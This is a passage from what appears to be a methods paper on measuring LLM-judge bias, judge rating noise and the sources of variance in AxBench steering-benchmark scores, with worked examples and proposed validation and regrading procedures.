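Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points, on average, to any reply with bullet points, and method A uses them in 70% of its replies and method B in 20%. The judge then overstates A's lead by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.1 points. With 2,500 outputs per method and the typical error of 0.5 points from earlier, the random error in the gap is about 0.015 points, so the false lead would look highly significant. Ten times as many outputs would reduce the random error to about 0.005 points but would not change the false lead.

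Adding judges helps only if their biases differ. Two judges that both overrate responses with bullet points will agree with each other, so a high alpha among language models cannot replace a comparison with people.

AxBench may have a bias of this kind, because GPT-4o mini both wrote the positive training responses and rates the outputs. If it rates text like its own more highly, it will favour methods that learn to imitate those responses over methods that do not, such as SAE steering. Jafari and colleagues raise this concern about steering research in general. SteerScope avoids the overlap by using DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the training responses and keeping GPT-4o mini as the judge. Neither paper measures the size of the effect.

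### Length and style

Answer length may also bias the judge. The RePS paper by Wu and colleagues reports that scores rose when they trained without the end-of-text token, which marks the end of a reply, and suggests that judges may prefer longer answers. A model that has not learned to stop will tend to write until it reaches the benchmark's length limit. The fluency prompt tells the judge to ignore completeness, so breaking off mid-sentence should not lower a reply's fluency score.

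A longer reply may get a higher concept rating because the judge is biased, or because the reply has more room to mention casinos and deserves the rating. Even if the rating is accurate, the score still partly reflects a training choice that has little to do with steering.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured several biases in five judge models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Style had the largest effect, with bias scores from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of markdown formatting (headings, bold type and bullet points) over plain prose. Answer order had little effect (0.04 or less). Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers (+0.24 to +0.44), Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral on length (−0.04).

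These figures come from pairwise comparisons, in which the judge sees two answers side by side and any difference in formatting is obvious. AxBench's judge rates one reply at a time against a rubric, so the biases could be weaker or take another form. Soumik also tested GPT-4o, not the smaller GPT-4o mini. The results are a reason to test for length and style bias in steering benchmarks, but they do not measure its size there.

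The formatting result could matter for AxBench's ranking. The benchmark's template for positive training responses, which Yang and colleagues reprint, specifies plain text. Methods trained on these responses may learn to write plain prose, while a prompted Gemma can keep its usual headings and bullet points. A judge that scores markdown higher would then favour prompting, which came first in AxBench.

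Pan and colleagues tested for length bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict stayed below 0.28 for every value. When they kept only the pairs whose lengths were within 20% of each other, the ranking of the methods did not change. The second test is more useful because even a weak preference for length can affect the ranking if one method consistently produces longer outputs.

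### A validation procedure

These studies suggest how to check a judge before using it to rank steering methods.

The sample of outputs used to check the judge should cover every method in the comparison, on the same concepts and instructions, because a judge that is accurate on LoRA may not be accurate on DPO. For each method, it should include outputs at the chosen steering factor and at a weaker and a stronger one, since the judge's ratings also determine which factor is chosen. It should include extra borderline outputs, especially those with a concept rating of 0 or 1, because a one-level change there affects the steering score most. Any average over the sample must then weight each kind of output by its share of the full benchmark.

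The judge should be tested on some outputs whose correct score is known. SteerScope includes a control that computes a DiffMean vector after randomly shuffling the positive and negative labels of the training examples. Outputs steered with this vector should score no higher on the concept than unsteered text. Another simple control is to give the judge a normal output with the description of an unrelated concept. The judge should nearly always score this pair 0.

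**Number of raters.** The raters should use the judge's rubric without knowing the method, the factor or the judge's rating. At least three people should rate some of the same outputs, to show how well people agree with each other. Beyond that, rating more outputs is more efficient than collecting more ratings of each one. Given the error sizes estimated from AxBench's check, measuring the difference in judge bias between two methods to within 0.1 points takes about 410 outputs per method with one rating each, or about 270 with three ratings each, which is more than 800 ratings per method. Measuring it to within 0.2 points takes about 100 outputs per method with one rating each. Any rule for excluding a rater should be set in advance and based on the control items, not on agreement with the judge.

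**Testing for bias that differs between methods.** One can measure the judge's bias on each method by subtracting the average human rating from the judge's rating for each output, then averaging these differences within the method. If the averages are about the same for every method, the comparison is fair even if the judge is harsh or lenient. If the judge overrates method A by 0.15 points and method B by 0.05, 0.1 points of A's lead come from the judge. The calculation should cover the steering score as well as each subscore, because the harmonic mean can magnify a small difference, as in the drawers example.

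To look for a cause, the experimenter can edit the outputs and have the judge rate them again. They can cut every reply to the same number of tokens to test the effect of length, or strip out the markdown to test the effect of style. If the gap between two methods shrinks after the edit, that feature accounted for part of it. A second judge from another company can rate a sample of the outputs cheaply. The gap between methods under each judge matters more in this comparison than the judges' overall agreement.

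If the human ratings show that the judge's bias differs between methods, the experimenter can subtract each method's estimated bias from its score. The corrected gap is then no more precise than the bias estimates, which depend on the size of the human sample. If the estimated difference in bias has a margin of error of 0.2 points, a lead of 0.1 could still be due to error, however many outputs the judge has rated.

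## How much scores change when the same outputs are graded again

A judge's ratings of the same output can differ from one run to the next, as well as from the ratings of people and other judges. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge for AxBench between December 2024 and January 2025, at the default temperature of 1.0, which makes a model's replies partly random. Grading the same stored outputs again would probably have changed some ratings. AxBench's table gives one average score per method and site, with no estimate of how much a second grading would change it.

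### Why identical text gets different ratings

A language model chooses each token by computing a number z for every candidate and sampling one with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, a judge that puts 60% on a rating of 1 and 40% on a rating of 2 will return both ratings over repeated calls. AxBench's judge writes an explanation before its rating, so random differences in the explanation's wording can also change the rating. Lowering T concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and at T = 0 the model always picks that token, which should make every reply identical.

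Hosted models still vary at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Batch size depends on traffic, so the same request can produce slightly different values of z at busy and quiet times. Standard software has the same problem on a researcher's own machine, so even a downloaded judge may vary between runs unless the software adds numbers in the same order for every batch size.

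Such small differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested language models as judges of safety and found that some changed their votes between runs at temperature 0. It attributes the changes to pairs of answers that the model judged about equally safe. When the judge writes an explanation, its vote has more chances to change, since one different word near the start can alter everything after it.

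Changing the judge model's version can also change the ratings. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as judges. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, version 4.5 rated the answers 8.33 out of 10 on average, and version 4.6 rated the same answers 7.64. On another benchmark, the two versions ordered about 5 of 45 pairs of models differently. A change of similar size could go unnoticed when the judge is identified by a general name that doesn't specify the version, as in AxBench.

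### How often verdicts flip

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested AxBench's judge model, GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4.1 mini. Each model compared each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. The flip rate, the share of trials that went against the majority verdict, averaged 13.6%. Most of the flips came from a minority of pairs. For GPT-4o mini, the median flip rate was 4%, with 8 pairs that never flipped and 8 that had flip rates above 20%. At temperature 0, with ten trials per pair, the average fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

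Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes flips more likely than in a typical comparison. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so some flips may be due to that order. With only 29 pairs, the 95% interval for GPT-4o mini's average at temperature 1 runs from 7.7% to 19.4%.

Ayyagari tested fixed judge versions at temperature 0 on a much larger scale. Four judges compared answers from ten models with a reference answer, and each judged every comparison ten times. There were 5,000 comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2. Here the flip rate is the share of run pairs with different verdicts on the same comparison. On Arena-Hard it was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.7%. As in Yagubyan's data, the flips were concentrated in a minority of comparisons.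 Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and about 40% of run pairs differed on those.

The two studies' flip rates are not directly comparable because they count flips differently. For example, if 10% of the verdicts on an item go against the majority, two verdicts drawn at random differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Yagubyan's 13.6% would be between 14% and 24% if counted Ayyagari's way.

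Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that aisev, safety evaluation software published by Japan's AI Safety Institute, did not set a temperature for its judge, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 runs, pass/fail verdicts on items near the boundary disagreed up to about 50% of the time. Even when Tamba restricted the judge to its single most probable token, one or two of seven borderline items flipped. These rates come from the hardest items, so they are weak evidence about the average item. Tamba also notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer a temperature setting, so anyone using them as judges cannot apply the usual remedy of lowering it.

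The flip rates in all three studies are for pairwise or pass/fail verdicts, so they are only a rough guide to AxBench, which rates each answer 0, 1 or 2. A pairwise verdict can flip when two answers are very close, even if each would get a stable rating on its own. A pass/fail verdict has only one boundary where regrading can change the result, while AxBench's scale has two.

### Repeated ratings on a scale

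Studies that repeated numerical ratings come closer to AxBench's procedure. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 items per task ten times, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, on qualities such as faithfulness to a source text. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 responses for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, five times at each of three temperatures. Yagubyan's two judges also rated each answer on its own 50 times, and Ayyagari's judges rated the MT-Bench answers ten times.

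| Study | Temperature | Scale | Typical standard deviation for one item | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | 1 | 1 to 10 | 0.60 | 7% |
| Bohacek and colleagues | 1 | −10 to 10 | 1.01 | 5% |
| Bohacek and colleagues | 0 | −10 to 10 | 0.07 | 0.3% |
| Dalerci and colleagues | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.043 to 0.054 | 4% to 5% |
| Ayyagari (Gemini, first questions) | 0 | 1 to 10 | 0.11 | 1% |

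*EduPanel* (2026), which uses language models to rate teaching videos from 1 to 5, found variation in the same range. Over three passes, the standard deviation was about 0.13 for a Gemini judge and 0.25 for a GPT judge, or 3% and 6% of the scale.

On AxBench's scale, 5% of the range is 0.1 points, but a single rating can change only by whole points, and one point is half the scale. An average standard deviation of 0.1 could mean, for example, that three-quarters of the ratings never change and the rest move by a point one time in five. None of these studies regraded AxBench's outputs with its three prompts, so they suggest a plausible amount of noise but don't show how often AxBench's ratings would change.

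Bohacek and colleagues also report that the judge's average ratings tracked the intended level of sycophancy about equally well at all three temperatures, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. This is reassuring only for large differences, because the responses came from three widely separated levels. The lowest and highest of these levels averaged −9.2 and 9.5 across the full dataset. Regrading could much more easily change the order of steering methods whose scores differ by a few hundredths of a point.

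### From a changed rating to a changed score

Take an output that usually gets 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for a steering score of 1.5. Its concept rating falls to 0 one time in ten and rises to 2 one time in ten. The average concept rating is still 1, but the expected steering score is

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.4

The fall lowers the score by 1.5 points and the rise raises it by only 0.5, so symmetric noise in the rating lowers the score on average. The loss is greater when all three ratings vary. If an output usually gets three 1s, and each rating independently falls or rises with the same probabilities as before, the chance that none of them is 0 is 0.9³ = 73%, and the expected score drops from 1 to 0.78.

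At the bottom of the scale, noise can only raise a rating. An output that deserves 0 for the concept and 2 on the other two ratings should score 0 overall, but if the judge gives it 1 for the concept one time in ten, its expected score is 0.15. Noise therefore tends to raise the scores of methods that often miss the concept and lower the scores of methods that usually express it.

This can narrow the gap between two methods' average scores. For example, 20% of a weak method's outputs might deserve 1, 2 and 2 and the rest 0, 2 and 2, while a strong method has the reverse proportions. A perfectly consistent judge would give the methods averages of 0.30 and 1.20. With the noise just described, the expected averages are 0.40 and 1.15, so the gap shrinks from 0.90 to 0.75. Grading more outputs would not restore the gap, because the noise changes each output's expected score.

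Grading the same outputs several times can undo much of this if the experimenter combines the ratings before computing the score. With three gradings, the median concept rating of the first example is 0 only 2.8% of the time, and the expected score is 1.47. Averaging the three steering scores instead leaves the expected score at 1.4. Scores based on medians are not comparable with scores from a single grading, so all methods in a comparison need to be scored the same way.

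### Noise in a method's average

Averaging over more outputs reduces the random part of the noise. In the example with an expected score of 1.4, the steering score of a single output has a standard deviation of 0.49 between gradings. If outputs vary independently, the average over n outputs has a standard deviation of 0.49/√n. The table compares this case with a milder one in which only one output in eight is unstable, about the share of Arena-Hard comparisons on which Gemini's verdict ever changed.

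| Outputs in the average | Every output unstable | One output in eight unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (one concept) | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 100 (SFT at one site) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2,500 (most methods at one site) | 0.01 | 0.003 |

Regrading is therefore very unlikely to reverse AxBench's larger gaps. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, DiffMean scored 0.322 and SAE steering 0.191, a gap of 0.131. Even if every output were unstable, the standard deviation of the gap would be about 0.014. But at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, LoReFT scored 0.701 and prompting 0.698. Judge noise could reverse that order even in the milder case, where the standard deviation of the gap is 0.005. Scores for a single concept are so noisy that one grading is weak evidence of which of two similar methods did better on it.

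Ayyagari found the same contrast. With Gemini as the judge, the sets of top one, three and five models were identical in all ten runs, despite a flip rate of about 5%. But two Llama models with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2 swapped places in four of the ten runs. The higher ranks also changed with noisier judges. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs.

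### When repeat grading or a fixed version helps

Repeat grading is most useful when there are few outputs. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do interpretability research, uses GPT-4o at temperature 0 to grade the steering of each SAE feature on 20 prompts, and averages two passes. If most ratings repeat exactly at that temperature, the second pass will change the average little. At temperature 1, the ratings would be noisier, and a second pass would remove more noise.

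The benefit of further gradings depends on the item. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Raising that agreement to 90% took 3 trials on average, and 95% took 11. For pairs with flip rates of at least 10%, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and 50 trials were not enough to reach 95%. It therefore makes sense to grade every output a few times and then regrade those whose ratings changed, provided that the same rule applies to every method. When new outputs are easy to generate, grading them is usually a better use of judge calls than regrading old ones, because it also averages out the differences between outputs.

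Grading at temperature 0 makes ratings more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. If the judge assigns 55% probability to a rating of 1 and 45% to a rating of 2, it will return 1 nearly every time at temperature 0. Many gradings at temperature 1 would average about 1.45, which shows that the output is borderline.

Using a fixed version of the judge matters most when scores come from different dates. If someone grades a new method today and copies an older method's score from a paper, a change of judge can look like a difference between methods. Requesting a dated version avoids this only until the provider withdraws it. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. It is safer to keep the old method's outputs and grade both methods with the same judge at the same time.

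Neither remedy corrects a judge's consistent errors. *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about compilers, had GPT-5.4 Mini regrade 900 stored responses from nine models. Every model's score stayed within 1.15 points of the original on a 100-point scale. A different judge, GPT-4.1, scored the models 1.21 to 6.67 points higher, so changing the judge could shift one model relative to another by up to about 5.5 points. Dalerci and colleagues likewise found that scores for the same item varied two to four times as much between three judges as between repeated gradings by GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini was the strictest of the three on faithfulness for 90% of items, which regrading with GPT-4o mini alone would never reveal.

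*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compares adding items with adding judges. On three of four benchmarks, two judges with 30 items gave more reliable scores than one judge could reach with any number of items. This result depends on which judges are treated as interchangeable. The pool had nine judges, and when it was limited to the six current-generation ones, a single judge could reach the reliability threshold on three of the four benchmarks.

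Uncertainty from the limited set of prompts would remain even if the judge were perfectly repeatable. With Gemini as the judge, Ayyagari could not reliably separate 6 of the 9 pairs of models ranked next to each other on Arena-Hard, and removing the judge's run-to-run noise did not change that number.

### The regrading test

Published error bars may leave out judge noise entirely. Yang and colleagues give 95% intervals in SteerScope based on 5,000 resamplings of the concepts, and state that these do not cover uncertainty from judging. Measuring it requires no new training or generation:

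1. Store every held-out output with its instruction and concept, along with the judge's prompts, settings and reported version.
2. Grade the full set several times with fresh calls. Ayyagari recommends at least five gradings, and suggests adding a harmless unique string to each prompt so that the provider cannot return a saved reply.
3. Compute each method's average steering score separately for each grading, and report the standard deviation of those averages.
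4. Compute the gap between each pair of methods within each grading, and report its standard deviation and how often its sign changes.
5. For each subscore, report how often ratings changed, with changes between 0 and 1 listed separately.

An evaluation also needs a rule for handling judge replies that contain no usable rating, because the averages will also vary if each grading silently drops different outputs. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini's replies had no readable verdict. Requiring the judge to reply in a fixed data format removed nearly all of these failures.

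*ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, used a fixed version of GPT-5.4 to grade 10,000 stored outputs three times. The standard deviation across gradings was 3.0 to 3.8 points for a single task, but only 0.12 for one system's average score, which was 77.36, 77.27 and 77.50. Giving that system a specialized workflow raised its score by 3.16, 3.32 and 3.61 points in the three gradings, so judge noise cannot explain the improvement.

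Grading one method's held-out AxBench outputs at one site five times would cost about $4.50 at the prices Wu and colleagues paid. A standard deviation estimated from only five averages is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The scores of individual outputs provide a cross-check. If v is the average variance of one output's score across gradings, n is the number of outputs, and the noise is independent across outputs, the method's average should have a standard deviation of √(v/n).

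A much larger spread suggests that something affected many outputs at once. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, reports four gradings of the same 100 replies by one judge at temperature 0. The judge found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable, and its verdict on 18 replies changed at least once across the last three gradings. That many changes implies random noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4 replies per grading, which fits the last three totals. The first total is 8 above their average, nearly three times the gap that this noise would typically produce. The judge saw replies from several models together in shuffled order, so a change in the surrounding replies is one possible cause. An experimenter who sees a jump like this should check the judge's version, prompts and output limits before treating it as random noise.

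## Separating the sources of variation in a full run

Regrading stored outputs repeats only the last step of an evaluation. A full replicate run also trains new steering vectors and generates new text, so its score can vary much more. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build web applications, measured both kinds of variation. Five gradings of one stored set of applications built by Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 37.6%, with a standard error of 1.0 points. Five fresh builds from the same six specifications averaged 19.4%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The stored applications were probably much better than the model's usual work, which regrading them could not have shown.

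### What can differ between two runs

Two runs of the same steering method on AxBench could differ in six ways:

- **Concepts.** The 500 concepts at a site are a sample of those someone might want to steer towards, and another sample could be easier or harder.
- **Instructions.** Casinos fit more naturally into an answer about holiday plans than into one about repotting a houseplant.
- **Training data.** GPT-4o mini would write different positive examples if someone ran the same data-generation prompt again.
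- **Training seed.** A trained vector depends on its random starting values and on the order of its training examples.
- **Sampled text.** The same vector and instruction give a different reply each time the model samples one.
- **Judge ratings.** The judge may rate the same reply differently on another call.

The steering factor can also change between runs, because the experimenter chooses it based on graded samples of generated text. It varies only because the vector, the text and the ratings vary, so it isn't a separate source of randomness.

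### A formula for the variance of the mean

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, studied game-playing agents with a method from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics developed for exam scores and ratings. The method treats a score as a sum of independent contributions and divides the variance of each by the number of times the experiment sampled it. For a steering benchmark, the variance of the mean steering score m is

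Var(m) = V_shared + σ²_con/C + σ²_ins/(C·I) + σ²_data/(C·D) + σ²_train/(C·D·S) + σ²_gen/(C·D·S·I·G) + σ²_judge/(C·D·S·I·G·J)

Each σ² is the variance that one source adds to the steering score of a single output. V_shared covers anything that moves the scores of all concepts together. The other symbols are as follows, with the numbers for AxBench's held-out test of a trained vector:

| Source | Variance | Count | Count in AxBench | AxBench's divisor |
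|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | σ²_con | C concepts | 500 | 500 |
| Instructions | σ²_ins | I instructions per concept | 5 | 2,500 |
| Training data | σ²_data | D datasets per concept | 1 | 500 |
| Training seed | σ²_train | S seeds per dataset | 1 | 500 |
| Sampled text | σ²_gen | G texts per vector and instruction | 1 | 2,500 |
| Judge ratings | σ²_judge | J gradings per text | 1 | 2,500 |

A retrained vector may happen to suit some instructions better than others. Reveron-Fonseca gives the equivalent effect its own term. With only one text per instruction, an experimenter cannot separate this effect from chance in generation, so σ²_gen includes both here.

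The concept term belongs in the formula only if the claim extends beyond the 500 listed concepts. In a comparison of two methods on the same list, the part of a concept's difficulty that affects both methods equally cancels out.

### What AxBench scores show so far

No published study appears to split the variation in AxBench scores among training seed, sampled text and judge. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Beyond Steering Vector*. They propose FLAS, which trains one network to compute the steering edit for any concept from its description. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B with 100 concepts absent from its training data and ten instructions per concept.

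The concepts' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.241, while outputs for the same concept had a typical standard deviation of 0.427. Some of the variation between concept averages is noise, because an average of ten outputs has a standard error of about 0.427/√10 = 0.135. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a standard deviation of √(0.241² − 0.135²) ≈ 0.20 for real differences between concepts. Roughly four-fifths of the variance in a single output's score therefore arises within a concept. This within-concept variance combines the effects of the instruction, the sampled text and the judge, which can't be separated because each instruction had one text and one grading.

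Although most variation is within concepts, 1,000 outputs on 100 concepts are less informative than 1,000 independent outputs, because each group of ten shares a concept. The standard deviation over all outputs is 0.495, so treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.495/√1,000 = 0.016. For a claim about new concepts, the correct standard error is at least 0.241/√100 = 0.024, the figure Jin and colleagues use.

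They also split 500 unseen concepts into five groups of 100, and the group averages ranged from 0.994 to 1.023. The table labels the groups by seed, but the seeds only determined which concepts went into each group. All five groups used the same trained network, so their close agreement suggests that the average depends little on which concepts are sampled, but it doesn't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

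Researchers had found by 2024 that steering effects vary widely between inputs. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) show one form of this variation in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. They computed DiffMean vectors from biomedical questions and answers, with ordinary instructions as the contrast, and used them to steer two models on 128 unrelated instructions. For each instruction, a judge compared the steered and unsteered replies and named the most prominent concept steering added.

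With one of these vectors, the added concepts included immune signalling, mouse models and an increase in fuel consumption from heavy traffic. Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how similar the concept descriptions were to one another, with identical descriptions scoring 1. DiffMean averaged between 0.14 and 0.21 across the four combinations of model and layer. Narrower directions they extracted from the same data averaged 0.33 to 0.46.

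Sampling and judging probably account for some of this scatter, since the experiment repeated neither step. The size of the effect also depended on the vector. In a second dataset, of unsafe replies, one DiffMean vector consistently produced text about cyberattacks and reached 0.50, while the other three stayed below 0.25. A vector that mixes several themes will tend to have a larger σ²_ins, and its score on a concept will depend more on which five instructions the benchmark drew.

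### What more concepts do not average out

AxBench trains a separate vector for each concept, so random variation in training the vector for gambling should not affect the vector for ornithology. If this variation is independent across concepts and gives each concept's score a standard deviation of 0.15, the resulting standard deviation of the average over 500 concepts is only 0.15/√500 ≈ 0.007.

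The independence matters a great deal. If the training errors of any two concepts have a correlation of ρ, the variance that training adds to the average is

σ²_train × [(1 − ρ)/C + ρ]

Only the first part shrinks as C grows. A correlation of 0.01 raises the 0.007 to 0.016, which is what 84 independent concepts would give. A correlation of 0.05 raises it to 0.034, equivalent to about 19 independent concepts.

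Correlations this small could easily arise. For example, if a training script resets its random generator to the same seed before each concept, every vector starts from the same random direction and is trained on its examples in the same order. AxBench's shared pool of negative examples has a similar effect on the data term.

Other shared components are fixed within a study. All 500 concepts use the same hyperparameters (such as the learning rate), data-generation prompt and judge version. Changing any of these could raise or lower scores on most concepts together, so a longer concept list does not reduce their effect. Replicate runs do not reveal the effect either, because they keep the settings fixed. It appears only when someone changes a setting or compares scores from two papers that used different settings.

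An experimenter can test whether training noise is independent across concepts by retraining the whole benchmark with several seeds. If it is independent, the benchmark average should have a standard deviation of √(v/C), as in the cross-check for judge noise, but v is now the average variance of one concept's score across seeds. A clearly larger standard deviation means that some of the noise is shared across concepts.

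*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) averaged scores over three random seeds when comparing training settings and choices of which prompt tokens to steer, using ten AxBench concepts for each model. These averages are less noisy than scores from a single run, but testing for shared noise requires the separate score for each seed and concept. Even with those scores, three seeds would give only a rough estimate of the shared noise.

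Training noise averages out much less when all the test items depend on one trained model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. They attribute any difference in scores to training, because the model always picked its most probable next token and the test questions stayed the same. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Most of the drop in the second run came from logic questions, where the score fell from about 55 to 35.6. One retrained model correctly classified 17.3% of true statements, down from 84.7%. Testing on more questions of the same kind would have measured that drop more precisely without reducing it.

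FLAS is in the same position, because a single network produces the edits for every concept. Jin and colleagues found that steering at layer 15 scored 0.946, significantly lower than the 1.015 at layer 20 in a test across the 100 concepts. Layer 10 scored higher than both, at 1.044. Each figure appears to come from one trained network, so the test across concepts cannot show whether the dip at layer 15 is a property of the layer or the result of an unlucky training run.

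### Experiments that isolate each source

An experimenter can measure the variance components by repeating progressively more of the pipeline. The table gives the variance of one concept's score over I instructions, with one text and one grading per instruction.

| Repeat | Keep fixed | Expected variance of one concept's score |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | Stored text | σ²_judge/I |
| Generation and grading | Stored vector | (σ²_gen + σ²_judge)/I |
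| Training and everything after it | Training data | σ²_train + (σ²_gen + σ²_judge)/I |
| Data generation and everything after it | Data-generation prompt | σ²_data + σ²_train + (σ²_gen + σ²_judge)/I |

Subtracting each row from the next isolates one source. Suppose the four variances with five instructions are 0.006, 0.024, 0.044 and 0.054. Then σ²_judge is 5 × 0.006 = 0.03, σ²_gen is 5 × (0.024 − 0.006) = 0.09, σ²_train is 0.044 − 0.024 = 0.02, and σ²_data is 0.054 − 0.044 = 0.01.

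The steering factor should stay fixed in all four experiments. Otherwise, a retrained vector may get a different factor, and the third row will mix the effects of retraining and changing the factor. Repeating the retraining experiment with the factor chosen again each time would show how much the full procedure varies.

Two runs per concept are enough to estimate the independent parts, because half the squared difference between a concept's two scores estimates their variance, and the experimenter can average these estimates over concepts. With 100 concepts, the estimate of σ²_train in the example would be about 0.020 ± 0.007. The same two runs give only one difference between benchmark averages, so any estimate of shared noise from them is very imprecise. Measuring shared noise well takes many full runs, regardless of how many concepts each run contains.

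*Vibe Code Bench* attributes 73.5% to 92.5% of the variance in its scores to generation, depending on the model, and the rest to grading. These figures overstate generation's share because each fresh application was graded only once, so the variation between applications includes grading noise. Subtracting the grading variance lowers the range to between 64% and 92%. Generation is still the larger source for all three models, though less clearly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 64%.

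Without the second experiment in the table, a researcher may attribute sampling noise to training. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with five seeds and listed the problems that each resulting model solved at most 10% of the time. With 32 attempts per problem, lists from different training seeds had an overlap of 0.751 (the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either). Two evaluations of one unchanged model had an overlap of 0.798. Fresh sampling alone therefore produced (1 − 0.798)/(1 − 0.751) = 81% as much disagreement as retraining did.

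That figure applies to a list with a sharp cutoff, where small changes near 10% decide whether a problem is included. Reveron-Fonseca found that the choice of summary can change how much of the variance each source accounts for, even with the same runs. Chance in evaluation accounted for 76% of the variance in a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about a hundred paired seeds with that verdict, but about ten with the final success rate. The steering score also has a sharp cutoff, since any subscore of 0 makes it 0. Its variance components could therefore differ from those of the concept rating, so each measure needs its own estimates.

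In *Genesis Steering* (2026), the random draw of training data made little difference. The paper compares steering vectors built from several random draws by how often they made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 100 test prompts. At a medium strength, five draws gave refusal rates of 53% or 54%, and another gave 60%. A vector from a different dataset, CoCoNot, gave 46%, and a random direction gave 18%. The choice of dataset thus mattered more than most of the random draws. However, refusal is a single, well-studied behaviour, and these vectors may be more stable than those for AxBench's odder concepts.

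### Where extra effort buys the most precision

The formula can show which kind of repetition is most useful. The variances below are invented, but the within-concept total of 0.18 matches the FLAS result, as does the concept variance:

σ²_con = 0.04, σ²_ins = 0.06, σ²_data = 0.01, σ²_train = 0.02, σ²_gen = 0.09, σ²_judge = 0.03

The starting design has 100 concepts, five instructions and one of everything else, with no shared component. Each row after the first doubles one count.

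| Design | Extra work | Standard deviation, claim about new concepts | Standard deviation, claim about these concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | None | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Two gradings per text | 500 regradings | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Two texts per instruction | 500 texts | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Ten instructions | 500 texts | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| Two training seeds | 100 trainings, 500 texts | 0.029 | 0.021 |
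| Two datasets | 100 datasets, 100 trainings, 500 texts | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| 200 concepts | 100 datasets, 100 trainings, 500 texts | 0.023 | Not applicable |

Doubling the number of concepts helps most because it halves every independent term. Grading the same text a second time reduces only the smallest term, so it helps least. Regenerating the text takes somewhat more compute than regrading it, but the new text also gets new ratings, which reduces the noise from both generation and grading.

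Adding a concept takes more outputs than the table suggests, because AxBench's procedure also uses 70 outputs per concept to choose the steering factor. Adding 100 concepts therefore requires 7,500 outputs. Using those outputs to test the original 100 concepts on more instructions would raise the number of instructions per concept from five to 80. The standard deviation would then be 0.027, still higher than the 0.023 from adding concepts, because extra instructions cannot reduce the variation from concepts, training data or training seeds.

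For a claim about a fixed list of concepts, adding a second training seed or dataset is the better use of compute. This ordering depends on the invented variances. If σ²_train were close to zero, as it would be for DiffMean, which has no random starting values, adding more instructions would improve precision with less compute.

Adding concepts does not reduce a component of variation that all concepts share. If that component has a standard deviation of 0.02, the starting design's total rises from 0.033 to 0.038. With 500 concepts, the independent terms shrink to 0.015, but the total is still 0.025, and even an infinite number of concepts could only bring it down to 0.02. Repeating a subset of the benchmark with another data-generation prompt, another judge or other hyperparameters would then be more useful than adding concepts.

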